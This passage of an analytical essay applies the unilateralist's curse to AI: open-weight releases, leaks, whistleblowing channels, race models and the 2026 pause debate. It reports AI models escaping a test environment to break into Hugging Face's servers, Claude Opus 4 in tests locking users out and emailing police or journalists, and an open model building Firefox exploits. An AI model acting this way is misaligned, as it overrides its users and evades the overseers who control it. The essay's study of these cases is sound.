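If other groups can train an equivalent model, guarding the original file more carefully won't stop them from releasing their own. The risk then depends on how many groups have the skill and the money, and on how they judge the release. Most of them probably mean well. A developer can talk to them, as OpenAI did with Leahy, and everyone can apply the principle of conformity.

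The risk that a recipient will break the conditions of access and leak the weights depends on how many people have copies. A leaker may want attention or dislike the company, and may never have asked whether the release would do good. Asking well-meaning people to defer to one another won't stop such a person. Distributing fewer copies helps, as does letting people use the model without giving them the weights.

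OpenAI shared the unreleased versions of GPT-2 with four research organisations under a legal agreement, and as far as is known, nobody leaked them. Grover's lead author told Shevlane that he vetted people who asked for his largest model by searching for their names online. Leaks can still happen when a company chooses its customers. In January 2024 the head of Mistral, a French developer, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a model.

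### How far open models trail in 2026

The gap between open and closed models now limits what a cautious developer can achieve by itself. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched an open model's score on a combined index of tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because no better open model had appeared. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, trailed by 177 days.

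Other estimates are longer, especially for hacking. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the gap averaged four months between January and May 2026. Its figure for hacking skills was six to seven months (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured a gap of four to seven months for hacking, down from six to ten for earlier models. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models did worse on tests with secret questions than on tests with public ones, perhaps because developers can train for public questions.

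| Who measured | What they compared | How far open models trailed |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best open model | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best American open model | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| AISI, summer 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
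| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

All of these leave out models that companies have built but not released, so the real gap is larger.

Most of the strongest open models come from Chinese developers such as Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek. In Epoch AI's data, the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are available only through the companies' own services. Some of these companies also release the weights of weaker models. In August 2025 OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b. Two days later it launched GPT-5, which scored well above gpt-oss-120b, and kept the weights closed. Meta, whose Llama models did much to popularise open weights, launched Muse Spark in April 2026 without releasing the weights.

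Chinese developers lead in open weights. If they all stopped releasing them, the best open model would fall back by about 84 days, to the level of Ergo, according to a rough estimate based on Raschka's figures. That delay would be significant, but several companies would have to agree to it, and Amazon could undo part of it with its next release. Competition also gives many developers reasons to release weights that have little to do with the common good.

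Theft could shorten the gap further. Fireworks AI, an American company that runs models for other businesses, disclosed in November that intruders had reached some customers' datasets and incomplete model weights. According to 林 (2026), in *警惕AI資安風險*, a Taiwanese news report, the company at first found no unauthorised access to customers' models. Intruders then got into its development machines through a breach at a cloud provider. The report links the attack to criminals who resell stolen access to AI models, so the weights may not have been the target. Even so, a developer that gives its weights to a hosting company is also trusting that company's suppliers.

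### How much risk a release adds

In 2024 Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued that releases should be judged by their marginal risk, meaning the harm they add beyond what people could already do with search engines, closed models and other tools. They found that most studies of misuse hadn't measured this. For example, a study may show that an open model can write convincing scam emails without measuring how much it helps scammers beyond the tools they already have.

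The harm that released weights can add is clearest with images. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse, examined one dark-web forum where users had posted more than 20,000 AI-generated images in a month. Its analysts judged nearly 3,000 of them illegal. The charity reported that offenders could download everything they needed to make such images and work offline, where no company could detect them.

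The evidence on hacking is newer. An October 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* concerns the web browser Firefox. Like the Linux developers who gave away the Meltdown secret, Firefox's developers publish fixes before users receive the update. Z.ai's open model GLM 5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The attacks required only one click from the victim.

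A stronger closed model could presumably do the same, and sooner. But its developer could notice the attempt and close the account, which nobody can do to a person running GLM 5.3 on their own machines. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's warning that the short lag leaves defenders less time to prepare. American government testers at CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, the previous version, was probably the best open model at hacking when it came out, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

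The added risk of releasing a leading model therefore depends on when an equivalent would have come out anyway and on what defenders do in the meantime. As with a dangerous finding, giving defenders access first shortens the time they are exposed. If an equivalent open model will arrive in four months and defenders need six to prepare, releasing the weights now leaves them exposed for six months. Giving them private access now instead, as Anthropic did in Project Glasswing, cuts that to two.

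American policy does little to provide this time. Open releases are the hardest to reverse, but the White House's voluntary review of new models reportedly doesn't cover them so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

### The case for openness

Most open models are far from dangerous, and people use them for things no large company would pay for. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, and East African farmers who use a small model on their phones to diagnose diseased cassava without a signal. In its survey of professional developers, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones. Mozilla has long campaigned for openness and is not neutral, but it also makes Firefox, so it knows the harm capable attackers can do.

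People who depend on a closed model can lose it when the developer raises the price, changes the model or shuts it down, but people who have a model's weights can keep using it. Weights also let researchers examine a model directly, as Zou and colleagues did with Vicuna. Rowan Zellers, Grover's lead author, thought the biggest danger was keeping models from researchers, because attackers would eventually build their own and defenders would have no way to respond.

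There is some evidence for that argument. Hugging Face, now the main website for sharing open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach that involved OpenAI. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told The Next Web that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit, replied that this was overstated because a criminal gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

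Hugh Zhang argued in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019) that technologies that deceive people, such as photo editing and GPT-2, lose much of their power once everyone knows about them. Knowing about a nerve agent protects nobody, so he accepted that society must restrict access to sufficiently dangerous weapons. On this view, the dispute over releasing a given model is mostly about what it can do. A model that writes fake reviews belongs with photo editing, while one that could guide a novice through making a virus belongs with the weapons. Hacking falls in between, because defenders can fix a flaw once they know of it, but only if they have time.

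Withholding model weights can also be a mistake. A company that sells access to its model loses income by releasing the weights, while everyone else shares the benefit. This is how the volunteer's dilemma leads to too little action. Commercial interest may already make a leading company more cautious than the curse requires. A smaller rival that wants users may lose little money by releasing its weights, or even gain some, so it has less financial reason to hold back when it is optimistic about a release.

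### A checklist before release

1. **Who could build an equivalent model, and when?** Count the groups that have the skill, including students who could get free computing power, and ask them what they intend. Use the lag for the ability that worries you, since the gap in hacking is longer than the gap in general ability. If five groups could match the model within six months and each has a 20% chance of releasing its version, there is a 67% chance that one of them will. Holding back is then worth about six months, which is valuable if defenders use it.
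2. **Will the conditions of access hold?** If people need only to use the model, host it and keep the weights. If they need the weights, count everyone who will be able to copy the file, including staff at hosting companies. A licence can deter a company with lawyers but will not stop an anonymous leaker.
3. **What will each stage tell you?** Before releasing the smallest version, write down which finding would stop the next release and who will look for it. OpenAI said in August 2019 that misuse or a partner's findings could change its plans, which made its stages more than a timetable. Small versions may also lack the dangerous ability altogether, in which case their safe release says little about the large one. Decide in advance what to do if somebody else publishes an equivalent halfway through.
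4. **Who loses if the weights stay private?** Ask the researchers and small organisations that would have used them. A smaller model, or supervised access to the full one, may give them most of what they need. If the model adds almost nothing to what anyone can already download, publish it.

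## Leaking, whistleblowing and resigning in public

An employee who thinks her company is about to release a dangerous model usually can't stop the release herself, but she can tell someone. How far the unilateralist's curse applies depends on whom she tells, because only some listeners will check her judgment before anything irreversible happens.

### Six ways to object

The table runs from the step that is easiest to undo to the one that is hardest.

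| Step | Can she undo it? | Who checks her judgment before harm can follow? |
|---|---|---|
| Objecting to a manager | Almost completely | Managers, who know the facts but may want the launch |
| Going to the board or a safety committee | Mostly, though people will remember who complained | Directors or safety staff, who can demand the documents |
| Reporting to a regulator | She can't take the information back, but few people have it | Officials, who can investigate or drop the case |
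| Resigning with a public statement | She can find another job but can't unsay it | Nobody beforehand, though former colleagues can answer her |
| Giving material to the press | No, once a story is out | Reporters, editors and their lawyers |
| Posting a mass of documents online | No | Nobody |

An employee who reports to a regulator leaves the decision to someone else instead of making it for everyone by leaking to the public. In the earlier example, five people each have a 15.9% chance of misjudging a step worth −1. If any of them can act directly, the chance that somebody does is 57.8%. If they can only report to an official who judges the case separately and is exactly as fallible as they are, the chance falls to about 9%. However, the official will also turn down about 16% of the warnings that deserved action.

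The press is a weaker check because a source turned down by one outlet can try another. If the five can go to any of three outlets, each as fallible as the official, the chance of harm is about 23%. Reporters are also better at checking whether a document is genuine than at judging whether publishing it is wise.

Even the source of a bulk leak loses control of the documents. In 2010, newspapers working with WikiLeaks published selected American diplomatic cables and removed the names of people at risk. An encrypted file of all the cables, about 250,000, was already circulating online, and in 2011 a book by two *Guardian* journalists printed the password. WikiLeaks then published all the cables with the names left in.

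What she discloses matters as much as the channel. A memo showing that a company had stopped monitoring its models would help an attacker very little, while a file describing how to train them could help a great deal. She can often make the same point without the technical details, which makes even a press leak safer.

An employee doesn't have to go through the table row by row. If her manager is the problem, she can start with the board, and if people will be hurt next week, a regulator that takes a year to act won't help. But skipping a row means giving up a check on her judgment, so she needs a specific reason to do it.

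### What speaking up costs

Insiders also face the volunteer's dilemma, and coming forward can badly damage their careers. In a 2010 study, Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees brought 17% of them to light, more than auditors or the Securities and Exchange Commission did. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said their employers had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties.

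Those were major scandals, and most reports concern less serious misconduct. In the 2013 National Business Ethics Survey of American workers, 21% of people who had reported misconduct said they suffered retaliation. Someone who accuses an AI company of endangering the public probably faces a risk closer to the 82%.

People report more wrongdoing when they stand to lose less by it. In health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, employees exposed 41% of the frauds in the 2010 study, compared with 14% in other industries. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the rewards led to more frivolous lawsuits.

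Many reports are wrong, or at least impossible to prove. NAVEX, which runs reporting hotlines for employers, found that in 2023 the median employer substantiated about 45% of the reports it investigated. If those employees had gone to newspapers instead, many false accusations would have become public.

Channels where reports are checked before anyone acts on them should be easy and safe to use. This reduces the volunteer's dilemma without making the unilateralist's curse much worse, because a mistaken report wastes an official's time but does little other harm. A company that punishes internal reports as harshly as leaks gives its employees no reason to report internally instead of leaking.

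### OpenAI's exit terms and the Right to Warn

In 2024, departing OpenAI employees had to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at stake, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after journalists reported on the terms.

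That June, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help them, because those laws protect people who report crimes, and many of the risks they feared weren't illegal. They asked companies to:

- stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks;
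- set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation;
- let staff discuss risks openly, as long as they protect trade secrets;
- not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The curse applies only to the last request. The signatories accepted that once an adequate anonymous process exists, employees should use it first. But they left each employee to judge whether it had failed, so the least patient one would still decide whether to go public. Security researchers solved a similar problem by agreeing on deadlines, and an employee can get some of the same benefit by setting a deadline when she makes her report.

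### The departures of 2026

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced his resignation on X on 8 September 2026. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure it faced, though not fake, and that researchers who saw the hazards carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped.

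Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, and said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Hubinger stayed in his job. His reply shows that at least some of the thousands of people who hadn't resigned agreed with Coxon about the danger but disagreed about what to do. Before Coxon spoke, an outsider might have taken their silence to mean that they saw little danger.

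Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*. Two other Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him, and Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development. A week later, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own AI bill, according to Solender (2026) in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. The speaker of New York's city council invited Coxon to testify in October, The Straits Times reported in *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

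It is hard to say how much of this was caused by Coxon's resignation alone. In July OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's servers, and Anthropic had made a similar announcement about its models around the same time. Politicians were already worried. Coxon also seems to have shared an opinion rather than a secret, and others could quickly dispute it, so the curse was a fairly small concern. The main harm was to his own career, since he said he was leaving the industry.

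David Robinson resigned from OpenAI a few weeks later, more quietly and with more specific criticism. He had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches. In an essay for *The Atlantic* on 3 October, he wrote that AI companies were not "nearly careful enough" and called for the rigour of a nuclear plant, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he argued that OpenAI's habit of releasing a product, finding problems and then fixing them guarantees regular failures, and that these failures grow as the systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it keeps improving its safety measures.

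### Three researchers and an outside evaluator

OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, became public on 1 October. The company said they had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said the company told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, a non-profit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach. Balesni worked with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable, and the three wrote that he had removed sensitive details before sharing anything. These accounts come from ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

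Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, adds that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research. The three say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the messages. OpenAI can reasonably argue from the unilateralist's curse that if every employee decides alone which details are harmless, the least cautious employee determines what leaves the company. But an evaluator under contract is one of the better checks available, because it understands the subject, can keep secrets and has no product to launch. Employees who become afraid to talk to evaluators may say nothing or go to a reporter.

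Internal channels had already failed at least once. Months before the Hugging Face breach, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives answered that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time. Twenty House Democrats, citing *The New York Times*, described this exchange in a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 29 October. They asked him to promise not to fire people who share safety information, and to keep the company's pause on its most capable models until somebody independent oversees them. The two employees had chosen the most reversible step, but the executives who judged their warning had an interest in launching on time.

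### Bengio's call to leave

On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, addressed an open letter to the researchers he had trained, published as *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). He wrote that for years he had believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. An employee at a leading AI company has the same motive, plus a salary, to conclude that staying does more good than leaving, so she has reason to discount her own estimate of the value of staying.

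Departures also change who is left. If 30 of a company's 100 researchers would object to a reckless launch and 20 of them quit, the objectors fall from 30% of the researchers to 12.5%, and the next warning comes from fewer people. But on Bengio's side of the argument, researchers who stay to object can give the company a reputation for caution that it hasn't earned.

An employee can judge some of the effects of resigning for herself. If her objections have changed a management decision in the past year, she would lose real influence by leaving. If they haven't, she is mostly contributing her labour. Her resignation also does more if she can explain it publicly, so before signing an exit agreement she should check whether it limits what she can say. Whether many resignations would slow AI development or only shift it to rivals depends on how the race between developers works.

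### What the law protects

No single American law protects private-sector whistleblowers. The table compares the main rules for AI.

| Law | What it protects | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Safety staff at frontier developers who report a catastrophic danger, or a breach of the act, to managers, the state attorney general or federal authorities | Most other staff, contractors, lesser dangers, and disclosures to the press or outside groups |
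| EU whistleblower directive, which has covered the AI Act since August 2026 | Workers, contractors and former staff who report breaches internally or to authorities, and in some cases publicly | Dangers that break no EU rule, and in practice many people who work outside the EU |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a US Senate bill from 2025 | Employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger, even a legal one, inside the company or to the government | Everyone, until Congress passes it |

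SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It also requires the largest developers to run an anonymous reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. The law doesn't protect a public post like Coxon's, and it would not have helped Korbak, because METR is neither his manager nor a public authority.

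The EU directive comes closest to setting out a full order of reporting channels. An employee can go to the authorities without first reporting to her company. She keeps her protection against retaliation if she goes public after the authorities have failed to act in time, normally three months, or if she reasonably believes there is an imminent danger to the public. Like a deadline in coordinated disclosure, the time limit restrains both the employee and the authorities.

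The American bill would close one of the largest gaps, since many of the most serious risks from AI aren't illegal. Sayidali and colleagues, who want stronger protections, note that federal employees have had the "substantial and specific danger" standard for decades and that courts haven't read it as requiring a catastrophe. In June 2026 Senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill with nearly the same text, but also covering contractors.

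Legal protections can do little to help whistleblowers win their cases. Law professor Richard Moberly studied the first three years of the whistleblower rules in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed after the Enron fraud, and found that only 3.6% of complainants won at the first stage. Companies can nearly always give another reason for a dismissal. SB 53 tries to address this. Once an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the employer must prove that it would have fired her anyway.

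### When the insider is an AI model

AI models now read companies' email, accounts and code, so a model may detect wrongdoing before any employee does. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4, when testers gave it access to a computer and told it to act boldly, sometimes locked users out of their systems and emailed journalists or the police about crimes the testers had staged. Some developers were furious, and Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, called the behavior a massive betrayal of trust.

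The models also showed poor judgment. When Anthropic tested 14 models with an automated tool later that year, some tried to report companies for plainly harmless acts, such as dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in sweets.

In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026 and uses in training, Anthropic accepts that a model could in principle be right to report severe misconduct to outsiders after exhausting other options. For now, though, it asks Claude to treat unauthorised reporting as essentially ruled out. Claude can object, ask for further authorisation or refuse to take part, and it can use a reporting channel if someone with the authority has given it one.

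Anthropic's reasons for restraint fit the curse well. Claude often sees only a fragment of a situation and can't verify who it is talking to or consult a colleague. People work hard to deceive it, and someone who wanted to send the police to a rival's office might only need to plant a fake invoice where the model would read it. All copies of a model share the same weights, so they tend to make the same mistakes, and asking a second copy provides little independent check.

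Even a small error rate can produce many false accusations when a model does a lot of work. Suppose a model handles a million office tasks a day and one in 10,000 involves serious fraud. If it reports 90% of the frauds and wrongly reports one innocent task in 1,000, it will send about 90 correct reports and 1,000 false ones every day. A human accountant with the same error rate might make one false accusation in several years.

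Anthropic concedes that its rule against models reporting wrongdoing departs from what an exemplary human professional would do. The rule is also convenient for Anthropic, because a model might be the first to see the company's own misconduct. As models take over more of a company's work, fewer employees are in a position to notice a crime, so the rule removes potential witnesses just as the human ones disappear. A model that refuses to help still obstructs a wrongdoer, but its refusal doesn't warn anyone.

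An internal channel for raising concerns, the remedy for human employees, would help here too. Anthropic says that some models working inside the company can already raise concerns directly, and other businesses could give their models a similar channel to a human reviewer. The reviewer would then have to spend time on the 1,090 daily reports, but the police wouldn't be sent to 1,000 innocent offices. The channel would work only if the reviewer didn't answer to the managers who might be accused.

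## Who counts as acting alone in a race between AI developers

Whether resignations slow AI development or only help a rival depends on the race between developers, and each side of the argument over that race can accuse the other of acting alone. A company that builds a more powerful model imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it, and a critic who managed to stop the company would also be deciding for everyone. A fairly good way to sort out these cases is to ask whose choice alone is enough to cause an irreversible change.

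| Choice | Can it settle the outcome by itself? | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| The leading developer builds a more capable model than anyone has before | Yes, if people lose control of the model | Not after that |
| A trailing developer catches up | Seldom, though it pushes the leader to hurry | Regulators could, unless it releases the weights |
| One developer pauses while others continue | No | It can start again, but may not regain its lead |
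| One person or government forces every developer to stop | Yes, for as long as the halt lasts | People disagree about how hard it would be to restart |

### The developer in front

The leading developer most resembles the nation that sprays aerosols. Several companies could each train the next, more capable model, and their estimates of the danger differ. If one of them trains it and the model escapes human control, the companies that held back suffer too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) makes this argument and suggests that the least cautious developer may determine the outcome. It cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects working towards artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several led by people who dismissed safety concerns.

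Most of those 72 shouldn't count towards the size of the group. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms racing to develop a dangerous technology. The risk of disaster depends only on how far the leader has got, so a trailing firm adds no risk of its own. That is a simplification, since a trailing company can release weights that other people misuse. But for the danger of losing control, the group should include only developers that could plausibly take the lead.

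Each advance is risky because nobody knows at what point a model would become uncontrollable, and the risk accumulates as developers continue. At every step, the capable developer most willing to go on decides whether to proceed. Every harmless step also makes the next one look safer, much as decades of harmless rabbits in Australia made it seem safe to introduce more.

### How competition wears down caution

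Racing can be dangerous even if nobody is too optimistic. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) show this in *Racing to the Precipice* with a model in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

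A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. They all choose the same safety level, so each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning in a rival's place is worth s × e to it, so it gains εse/µ. The cost is the extra risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which comes to ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

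s = µ/(en)

so the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. More teams make things worse because each one is less likely to win anyway, and so has less to lose by being reckless.

The table gives the chance of disaster when e = 1 and µ = 2. Setting µ = 2 means that the gap between the best and worst possible teams is twice what a team could gain by dropping all its precautions.

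| Teams | No team knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 10 | 80% | 82% | 82% |

Extra teams add danger except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a larger field is less likely to have a weak winner. With e = 0.5 and µ = 6, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 2.1% to 0.5%.

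Reducing enmity between teams lowers the risk in every version of the model. For five teams that know nothing about capabilities, halving enmity (e) from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk from 60% to 20%. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and encouraging teams to merge.

The surprising result that teams do worse when they know more about one another needs a qualification. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only if a small lead is very likely to decide the race. Otherwise openness helps on balance, because developers who discover that they are far apart compete less. This matters for any plan to slow down together, since developers can't do that without seeing what the others are doing.

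### Optimism or rivalry

Every team in the race model knows exactly how likely its AI is to cause a disaster, and it cuts corners because it wants to win. The unilateralist's curse assumes shared aims, so its remedies, such as lowering one's estimate of the value of acting or imagining a vote, do little to restrain a company that is racing.

Real developers can be both too optimistic and too competitive. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) describes a handful of companies racing for market share and investors' money, and calls this a recipe for the worst possible outcomes. Commercial pressure gives developers a reason to hurry and probably makes them more likely to believe that hurrying is safe.

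A developer can tell whether it faces the unilateralist's curse or a race by asking whether it would still build the next model if every rival had verifiably stopped. If it would, it thinks the step is good in itself and should worry that it is too optimistic. If it wouldn't, it is racing and needs an agreement with its rivals.

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew that all his competitors would pause too. Fudenberg and Koh quote his reply, "I think so." Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Such answers are easy to give when nobody is offering the agreement. Amodei has since called a pause undesirable as well as infeasible, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful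 AI first. This doesn't quite contradict his January answer, which assumed that everybody would stop.

### Critics who would decide for everyone

The test also applies to the companies' opponents, since anyone who forced them all to stop, for instance by sabotage, would be acting on their own judgment alone about the danger. Someone who campaigns for a ban, by contrast, only makes an argument and leaves the decision to legislators.

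The harm from a mistaken halt depends on whether people could reverse it. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks there is little risk of the world failing to restart AI for an extremely long time, because people don't forget about something so valuable. Wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that progress depends on the momentum of investment, that a pause would probably mean an AI winter, and that restarting would be difficult. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, argues that nobody will ever know for certain that an AI is safe, so a pause that lasts until someone does would never end.

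Grace has the stronger argument on the narrow question, because investors who have left a technology can come back to it and the research would still exist. Decker's point is a good reason to give any pause an end date or a standard of proof that somebody could meet. But even a temporary halt does some permanent harm. Amodei, who expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, has written that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. A ten-year delay would be a catastrophe for many people in his father's position, though humanity could recover from it and could not recover from extinction.

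### Why one developer's pause settles nothing

A developer that stops while the others carry on is in the same position as the nineteen nations that didn't spray. For a step worth −1, reducing the number of independent developers from five to four lowers the chance that one of them takes it only from 57.8% to 49.9%. The actual reduction is probably smaller, because the developer that stops is likely to be the most cautious of the five and would have been the least likely to take the step.

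So a solo pause has to work mainly by changing what other developers do. Fudenberg and Koh's model shows when this might work. Each of two firms advances its technology until it decides to stop for good. Further progress raises a firm's profits but risks a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. When the risk is low, a firm prefers to continue whatever its rival does, but when the risk is high enough, it prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops.

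If each firm sees at once when the other stops, neither goes past a certain point. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and will then also want to stop. The point comes when the proportional gain in profit from a little more progress, with the rival standing still, no longer exceeds the added risk. (The firms count only their own lost profits, so the public might well want them to stop much earlier.)

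The result depends on firms seeing each other's actions and trusting each other. If news of a stop travels too slowly, both firms may race until disaster is certain, because the one that stopped would lose too much before its rival responded. They always race to disaster if each thinks its rival is quite likely to be a fanatic who will never stop. With moderate trust, the firms may stop immediately or race to disaster, and with high trust the chance that two rational firms race for ever becomes very small.

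Quicker detection doesn't always help either. It can tempt each firm to wait until it has confirmed that the other has stopped, since stopping second is better than stopping first. The race then resembles a volunteer's dilemma, in which the first firm to pause takes most of the losses and everybody benefits.

Stopping is permanent in this model, so the model applies less well to a company that pauses for three months and then reassesses the situation. That kind of pause was at the centre of an argument in autumn 2026.

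### The SURA dispute

The blogger Scott Alexander started the argument with a post called *Against SURA*, which opposes "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness" (SURA). Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his definition in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Under SURA, AI companies that take the danger of misaligned AI seriously must stop even if they expect others to carry on. Their worried employees, including those who work on safety, must quit, and a worried country must restrict AI even if its rivals won't.

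Alexander wants a global pause, which he calls Plan A. But he thinks it probably won't happen, and that many of the futures in which humanity survives come from Plan C, his name for everything else. Plan C depends on the leading companies being careful. If the careful companies stop, careless ones take the lead, and if worried employees leave, the staff who remain are less worried. He therefore thinks stopping unilaterally sacrifices Plan C for at most a slightly better chance of Plan A.

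Others had made parts of this case. Anthropic warned in June that unilateral slowdowns could backfire if less cautious developers kept advancing, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026). Decker argues that a company can take precautions that slow it down, such as extra monitoring or a delay when something looks wrong, only if it has a lead to give up. An AI company sponsored his post, though he says his views are independent of it.

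Mowshowitz, a writer who covers AI closely, starts from the opposite presumption, that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone should stop unless they have a very good reason not to, and should tell others to stop as well. He concedes Alexander's strongest point, that a global pause is the best plan but an unlikely one. He thinks the two plans compete less than Alexander believes, because alarming the public and persuading companies to be careful each help both. He expects reasonable forms of unilateral stopping to help even without a global pause, but isn't sure.

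The AI safety researcher Irving objects in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) that Alexander chose the weakest version of a unilateral pause. In the version Irving defends, one leading company announces that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capabilities experiments too. It moves the staff who worked on them to safety research and products instead of firing them. If nobody follows, it resumes training.

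Irving thinks a company's promise to pause if the others do is not necessarily easier to get than a decision to pause first, because the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals were doing, which companies seldom do. A company that pauses first can define the pause to suit its own teams and tighten the definition later. But such a pause is harder for rivals to check, and Fudenberg and Koh's results suggest that this could be enough to stop them from following.

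An example with invented numbers shows how much it matters whether a company will resume if others don't follow its pause. Suppose a careful company would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it stayed in front, and a careless rival would have a 20% chance. If everyone paused and used the time well, the risk would be 3%. Stopping for good then lowers the risk only if the chance that the others follow is above about 59%. If the company would instead resume after three months without followers, having lost enough of its lead to raise the risk to 12%, that chance only has to be above about 22%.

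The answer also depends on how careful the careful company really is. If its true risk is 18%, stopping for good is worthwhile even with only a 12% chance that others will follow. A company that overrates its own carefulness will therefore keep racing when it should stop. Vitalik Buterin (2026), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, raises a similar objection in *Contra Scott on SURA*.

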